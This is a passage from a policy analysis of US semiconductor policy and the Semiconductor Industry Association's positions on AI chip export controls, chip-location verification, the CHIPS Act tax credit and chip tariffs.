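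American sales haven't stopped China from building its own chip industry either, and that industry was on course to supply half of the country's AI chips in 2026. After Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the chip. Critics conclude that Beijing will replace American chips whatever Washington does, so the sales only help Chinese AI developers in the meantime. The industry can answer that China pushed harder for local chips because earlier controls had made American supply unreliable. Both explanations could be true, and the H20 episode can't be used to tell them apart, because by 2025 Chinese buyers had faced six years of American restrictions and had little reason to trust that the latest offer would last.

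### The GAIN AI Act and the shortage of chips

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 was a bill to give American buyers priority for AI chips. A company that wanted a licence to sell them to a "country of concern" would have to certify that it had met US demand and that the sale would not create a backlog for American customers. If it couldn't, BIS would refuse the licence by default. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, led the effort to add the measure to the annual defence bill, which attracts proposals that might not pass alone because Congress passes it every year.

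Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, made the case for the bill in a letter to senators. Chips for China use the same packaging lines and high-bandwidth memory as chips for American buyers, so when these are scarce, more sales to China mean fewer chips at home. In late 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out for about the next 12 months. Nvidia had said publicly that there was no real shortage, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that "everything's sold out". Carson and Cass added that if supply was plentiful, the bill would cost Nvidia nothing, since it could supply American buyers first and then export.

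SIA had already asked congressional leaders to drop the measure, in a first-person letter on Neuffer's letterhead dated 5 September. It called the measure "an unprecedented expansion in scope and intent of export controls" (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025). It said a single American buyer could hold up an export indefinitely just by showing interest in the chips. Factories make many chips to order, so ordinary production time might count as a backlog even when nothing was scarce. Companies would also have to publish confidential details about prices and customers.

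These are good objections to how the bill would work, and they partly answer Carson and Cass. Even with plenty of supply, a company might not be able to certify that no American customer was waiting. But SIA's usual argument about research money is weak here. If American customers want the same chips at a similar price, a seller would lose little or no revenue by serving them first. It would lose more on chips that few Americans want, such as the H20, unless it could use the freed capacity to make chips they do want.

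The two letters also differed on the bill's scope. SIA said the bill would extend restrictions to more than 140 additional countries and cover chips for games consoles. Carson and Cass said it covered only countries under a US arms embargo and those that hosted their military or intelligence facilities. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) opposed the bill but described it as applying to "countries of concern", which fits the narrower reading, at least for the text under discussion that December. Brookings expected the bill to speed up China's AI ambitions and make it harder for American chipmakers to get a fair market price.

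Others shared SIA's opposition to the GAIN AI Act. ITI (2025), the technology trade group where Neuffer worked before SIA, argued that Chinese competitors would not face the same paperwork. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Congress left it out of the defence act it passed in December 2025.

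SIA also said in its letter that the bill would undermine the administration's AI Action Plan. The July 2025 plan called for more exports of American AI technology to friendly countries, and the administration set up the American AI Exports Program to promote packages of chips, software and services abroad. This was close to what SIA had wanted in place of the Diffusion Rule. But the plan also called for officials to explore ways to verify the location of AI chips and to press allies to match American equipment controls. Both ideas appeared in bills in Congress, and SIA opposed the location-verification bill.

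### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smuggling. It would require a way to check where advanced AI chips are, through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves. A signal-based system could time how long a chip takes to reply to a server. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip in Beijing could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 30 milliseconds. A faster reply would prove that the chip was closer, while a slower one would be much weaker evidence of its location because network delays could also cause it.

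Neuffer opposed the bill in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). He said SIA's members opposed illegal diversion but could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. He also said rushing into costly and unproven security features could undermine foreign trust in American chips.

In November 2026, however, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could build the system. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed his comments from an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to requests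 for comment.

This and Huang's remark to investors are the best evidence for a more general criticism, that a trade group chooses its technical arguments to protect its members' revenue. Foster supports the bill and was describing private conversations, so his account needs some caution. Even if he is right, Nvidia's ability to build the feature doesn't mean that every SIA member could, or that foreign customers would accept a chip that reports its location. SIA's commercial interest is a good reason to have independent engineers test claims such as "potentially infeasible", though that interest doesn't make the group's arguments wrong.

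### The MATCH Act and the 2026 defence bill

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the Trump administration had made no substantive update to chip controls since December 2024 and Congress was now trying to take the lead. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in April 2026, deals with chipmaking machines. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office presents the bill as a way to close gaps in the existing controls.

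It would work in stages:

1. Within 60 days, officials would list the equipment and Chinese factories that matter most, and they would start pressing allies at once to adopt matching controls (U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026)).
2. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls.
3. If they did not, Washington would extend the foreign direct product rule to cover their companies' sales.

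The bill would also ban exports of deep ultraviolet lithography machines to all of China. These machines are an older type than the most advanced ones, but they can still make fairly advanced chips. The bill itself would name five Chinese chip companies as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

SIA seems to have made no public statement on the MATCH Act, and its past arguments could be used for or against the bill. The bill would address SIA's complaint that Japanese and Dutch competitors faced looser rules. But it would do this by threatening to use the foreign direct product rule, which SIA criticised in 2023 for driving foreign companies away from American technology. The 150-day deadline is also tight, since Japan and the Netherlands took much longer than that to follow the October 2022 controls.

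The Dutch government objects to the threat. Its trade minister, Sjoerdsma, told parliament that countries should be responsible for their own export controls, according to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk summarising the minister's letters. China's commerce ministry warned that the bill would severely disrupt global chip supply chains, The Next Web reported after the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April.

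By July lawmakers were trying to add the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the next defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congressional leaders expected to release the text within days, but Congress had not yet voted on it.

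### The remote access rule

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on them in data centres abroad. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a data centre in Malaysia could legally rent a Chinese company the chips that Nvidia was not allowed to ship to it.

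BIS restricted this on 16 November 2026, about six weeks after Neuffer left SIA. Suppliers of advanced AI chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s, to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS counts linked data centres together so that operators can't avoid the limit by splitting work between sites. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

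The rule also requires licences for AI chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, though it exempts many sales to American-owned companies there. Although it repealed the Diffusion Rule, it brought back part of that rule's approach for these countries. It sets no national caps, so SIA's objection about India and Luxembourg doesn't apply, but chip suppliers will now have to find out who their customers' customers are.

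The remote access rule followed an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provided computing power to Chinese firms and that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation.

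Targeted News Service reported that Michael Robbins, Neuffer's successor, issued SIA's statement on the rule the same day. The rule took effect on 19 November, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on it.

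## The CHIPS Act, the investment tax credit and chip tariffs

SIA also wanted the government to make the United States a cheaper place to design and build chips. In *Testimony of David Isaacs* (2025), SIA's vice president of government affairs told the Senate Finance Committee that "defensive" measures such as tariffs and export controls were not enough without "affirmative" ones such as tax incentives, research funding and trade agreements. Neuffer had far more success with this half of his programme. The CHIPS and Science Act (CHIPS Act) became law in August 2022, and Congress increased its tax credit in 2025.

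### The case for subsidies

The US share of world chip manufacturing capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020, according to *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIA and BCG. The share fell because capacity grew faster worldwide than in the US, not because American factories closed in large numbers. US capacity grew by about 7% a year over those three decades, to roughly eight times its 1990 level, while world capacity grew by about 11% a year, to more than twenty times its 1990 level.

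To find out why companies were building elsewhere, Varas and colleagues compared the cost of building three types of factory and running them for ten years in different countries. The total was about 30% higher in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and 37–50% higher than in China. They attributed 40–70% of the gap to the incentives each government typically offered. So a factory that cost $20 billion over ten years in Taiwan would cost about $26 billion in the United States, and government incentives would explain $2.4–4.2 billion of the difference.

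They then estimated how many more factories federal money would attract. They took the new capacity that the world would need by 2030 and that nobody had yet started to develop, and forecast the US share of it under three policies:

| Federal programme | US share of that new capacity | New US factories, 2020–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 9 |
| $20 billion | 14% | 14 |
| $50 billion | 24% | 19 |

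By this forecast, companies would have built nine of the 19 factories without any new money. A $50 billion programme would therefore cost about $2.6 billion per factory, but $5 billion for each of the ten that companies would not have built otherwise.

In a second report, in April 2021, SIA and BCG examined the risk of relying on a few places for chips. They found that Taiwan had 92% of the capacity for the most advanced logic chips and South Korea had the rest. But they advised against trying to make everything at home, because if every region tried to supply itself, the initial investment would be at least $1 trillion and chip prices would rise by 35–65%. SIA wanted more American factories within a global supply chain, which is why it could support subsidies and oppose broad tariffs.

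### What the law pays for

The CHIPS Act provides $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for companies that build or expand chip factories. Most of the rest is for research. The act also created an investment tax credit worth 25% of the cost of building and equipping a factory that makes chips or chipmaking machines.

Companies that accept CHIPS Act subsidies cannot significantly expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, though there are exceptions for older types of chip. This is another limit that the United States imposes alone, but a company can avoid it by turning down the subsidy. SIA supported the law with that condition in it.

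By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans, for 40 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The department pays them as they reach agreed milestones. Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements, but by June 2026 there was no public record of a final award to any of them.

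President Trump told Congress in March 2025 to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act and said tariffs gave companies a better reason to build. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, thought grants should cover 4% or less of a project's cost. Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC brought their grants below that share by promising to invest more. Intel gave the government a 9.9% stake in return for $8.9 billion, and the deal released Intel from the milestones in its original factory award. Taxpayers now gain if Intel's shares rise, but the government has less power to make the company build what it promised.

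### The fight to extend the tax credit

The tax credit can be worth much more than a grant. Samsung's award of about $4.7 billion was 12.8% of the $37 billion it expected to spend in Texas, while a 35% credit on the same spending would come to as much as $13 billion.

In 2025 Congress raised the investment tax credit to 35% for property that companies put into service after that year, but kept the deadline for starting construction at 31 December 2026, Thomson Reuters reported. SIA had wanted more time and a wider credit. In his testimony, Isaacs praised two bills. One would extend the credit for ten years and include research and chip design, and the other would extend it and raise the rate to 35%.

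The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and 17 other business groups wrote to congressional leaders again in May 2026, urging them to extend and expand the investment tax credit. In SIA's *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit* (2026), Neuffer called the credit "a major driver of America's recent semiconductor resurgence." The *Multi-Association Letter Urging Congress to Extend, Expand Successful AMIC Semiconductor Tax Credit* (2026), published by the US-Taiwan Business Council, said the United States was one of the only major chip regions without a tax incentive for chip design. Adding one would help SIA members such as Nvidia, which design chips but own no factories.

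The letter also warned that letting the credit lapse would weaken support for projects already under way. This is only partly right. A factory still qualifies if construction starts before the deadline, even if it opens years later, so the risk is to later phases where construction has not begun.

The campaign has support in both parties. In *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee promised in August to work for an extension. On 19 November John Cornyn, a Republican from Texas, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced a bill to extend the deadline by five years, according to the Korean news report *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026). Both states have large foreign-owned chip factories. On 21 November SIA, by then led by Robbins, urged Congress to pass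 an extension before the end of the year. The bill was still with the Senate Finance Committee in late November, and unless Congress acts by 31 December, factories started in 2027 will get no credit.

### How much investment did the incentives cause?

The May 2026 letter credited the tax credit with more than $640 billion of investment across 140 projects. By November the total was over $825 billion across 160 projects. These figures count announced investments, as SIA's press release on the letter acknowledged, and companies had not yet spent much of the money. According to a footnote in the letter, some of the investments weren't eligible for the credit because the credit excludes chip design, research and materials production.

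SIA also counted projects announced before the law existed. Robert Casanova, its director of industry statistics, explained in *The CHIPS Act Has Already Sparked $200 Billion in Private Investments* that an earlier total ran from spring 2020, when members of Congress introduced the first version of the bill. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory that May. SIA had some reason to include early projects, since a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper found that chip companies were hiring in expectation of subsidies by June 2021. But a company that announced a factory in 2020 could not have known it would get a 25% credit.

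The letter said the investments were "more than tripling" US manufacturing capacity, but that is a forecast. SIA and BCG projected in May 2024 that US capacity would grow by 203% between 2022 and 2032, raising the US share of world capacity from 10% to 14%. The share would rise so little because world capacity would more than double over the same period. They also expected the United States to attract 28% of the industry's capital spending, although their other figures imply that it would get only about 17% of the new capacity. Part of this difference is probably because advanced factories need more expensive machines, and higher American costs may explain some of the rest.

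Several of the largest projects have fallen behind their first schedules:

| Factory | First planned start | Latest planned or actual start | Reasons for the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first in Phoenix | 2024 | 2025 | Too few skilled workers to install equipment |
| TSMC, second in Phoenix | 2026 | 2027 | Uncertain funding caused a delay, then AI demand brought the date forward from 2028 |
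| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Weak customer demand |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies |

The best evidence that the law changed companies' behavior comes from employment data. Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025) compared counties that had chip factories with counties that did not. They estimated that the CHIPS Act had directly created 15,000–16,000 jobs, far fewer than the 42,000 that SIA and Oxford Economics, a consultancy, forecast in 2021. Brookings (2025), which published the study, put the total including indirect effects at 30,000–45,000. Verhoogen said in Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight* that companies "aren't simply getting money to do something they would've done anyway".

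That is a fair reading of the job figures, but we can't tell from them what share of the $640 billion depended on subsidies. More jobs will come as factories open, though probably at a high cost per job. *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a 2026 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, studied the Arizona county that includes Phoenix and found that the federal money committed for each additional job was likely to stay high compared with ordinary stimulus spending. It pointed out that the law's main purpose was to secure the supply of chips, so jobs are a poor measure of its success.

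The AI boom has made the subsidies harder to defend. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) called the credit a subsidy for data centres and said Congress could end it by letting it expire. Chip companies with record sales can pay for their own factories, and strong demand was enough to make TSMC speed up its second factory in Phoenix.

The industry replies that a profitable company will still build wherever costs are lowest, and that other governments pay for factories too. Pat Gelsinger, by then Intel's former chief executive, pointed out in November that the latest Chinese state chip fund had about $47.5 billion, more than the $39 billion the CHIPS Act set aside for factories. This is a good argument for some subsidy, because higher profits don't close the cost gap. But it doesn't show that 35% is the right rate, or explain why every qualifying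 factory should get the credit, including those that companies would have built in the United States anyway.

### Tariffs on chips

Neuffer had objected since 2018 that tariffs on chips from China fall largely on chips that American companies designed or made. A company might make a chip in Oregon, send it to China for packaging and then pay a tariff to bring it back.

SIA was more open to tariffs on older-generation chips from Chinese companies. In December 2024 the US Trade Representative opened a case on these chips under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. Isaacs told the Senate committee that any tariffs should address specific problems, and gave these chips as an example, but he preferred joint action with allies. A year after opening the case, the Trade Representative ruled against China but set the new tariff at zero until June 2027. Chinese chips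 already faced a 50% tariff from an earlier case.

The larger threat to SIA's members came from Section 232, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began an investigation under that law into imports of chips and chipmaking equipment from every country. Isaacs warned that tariffs on equipment and materials would make American factories even more expensive. SIA estimated that each 1% added to tariffs on these inputs would raise the cost of building a factory by 0.64%. At that rate:

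- A 25% tariff would add 16% to construction costs, or $1.6 billion for a $10 billion factory.
- If the whole cost qualified for the 35% credit, the company would still pay about $1 billion more.

The government would in effect be taking back part of its own subsidy. Isaacs asked for tariffs to start slowly, because a factory can take five years or more to become fully operational. Isaacs also asked that companies keep their right to a refund of duties on parts they use in exported goods.

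He also suggested exempting the value of American content, possibly including design. For a chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan, this could remove a large part of the tariff. It would protect American design companies but weaken the tariff's incentive to make chips domestically. SIA represents both companies that import their chips and companies that make them in the United States, and this proposal mainly helps the importers.

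The argument against tariffs resembles the one against export controls. Isaacs told the senators that about 70% of US chip sales are to customers overseas, and that this revenue pays for research and new factories. If tariffs raise American companies' costs, foreign rivals can take some of those sales, as they can when the US government bans American exports. In both cases SIA wanted narrow measures and cooperation with allies. The trade agreement Isaacs proposed would have covered export controls too.

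Unlike a unilateral export control, a tariff on all imported chips also hits foreign companies that sell in the United States, and it can help an American company that makes its chips in the country. SIA shared the tariffs' main aim of more American factories, so its case against them depends mostly on practical questions, such as how much they add to construction costs and how quickly companies can find American suppliers.

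In August 2025 Trump said he would put a 100% tariff on chips but exempt companies that were building in the United States. The tariff that followed in January 2026 was set at 25%, covered only certain advanced chips and exempted those for American data centres. A review that could end this exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

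On 2 September Lutnick said a wider tariff was coming. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* described it as broad, but The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that he promised a "targeted" policy. Both articles said that companies producing or committing to produce in the United States would be exempt. The exemption would protect many of SIA's larger members with American factories, but the benefit to a company that only designs chips would depend on whether its supplier's factories counted.

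Gelsinger wanted both tariffs and the tax credit. He argued that neither can replace the other, because tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States and the credit makes it affordable. It's hard to tell how much the threat of tariffs contributed to investment. Supporters of tariffs can cite the rise in announced investment from $540 billion in March 2025 to $825 billion in November 2026, while the administration was threatening to tax imports, but AI demand soared and the tax credit rose to 35% in the same period. The increase doesn't disprove SIA's warning about construction costs either, because the January tariff did not cover chipmaking equipment.
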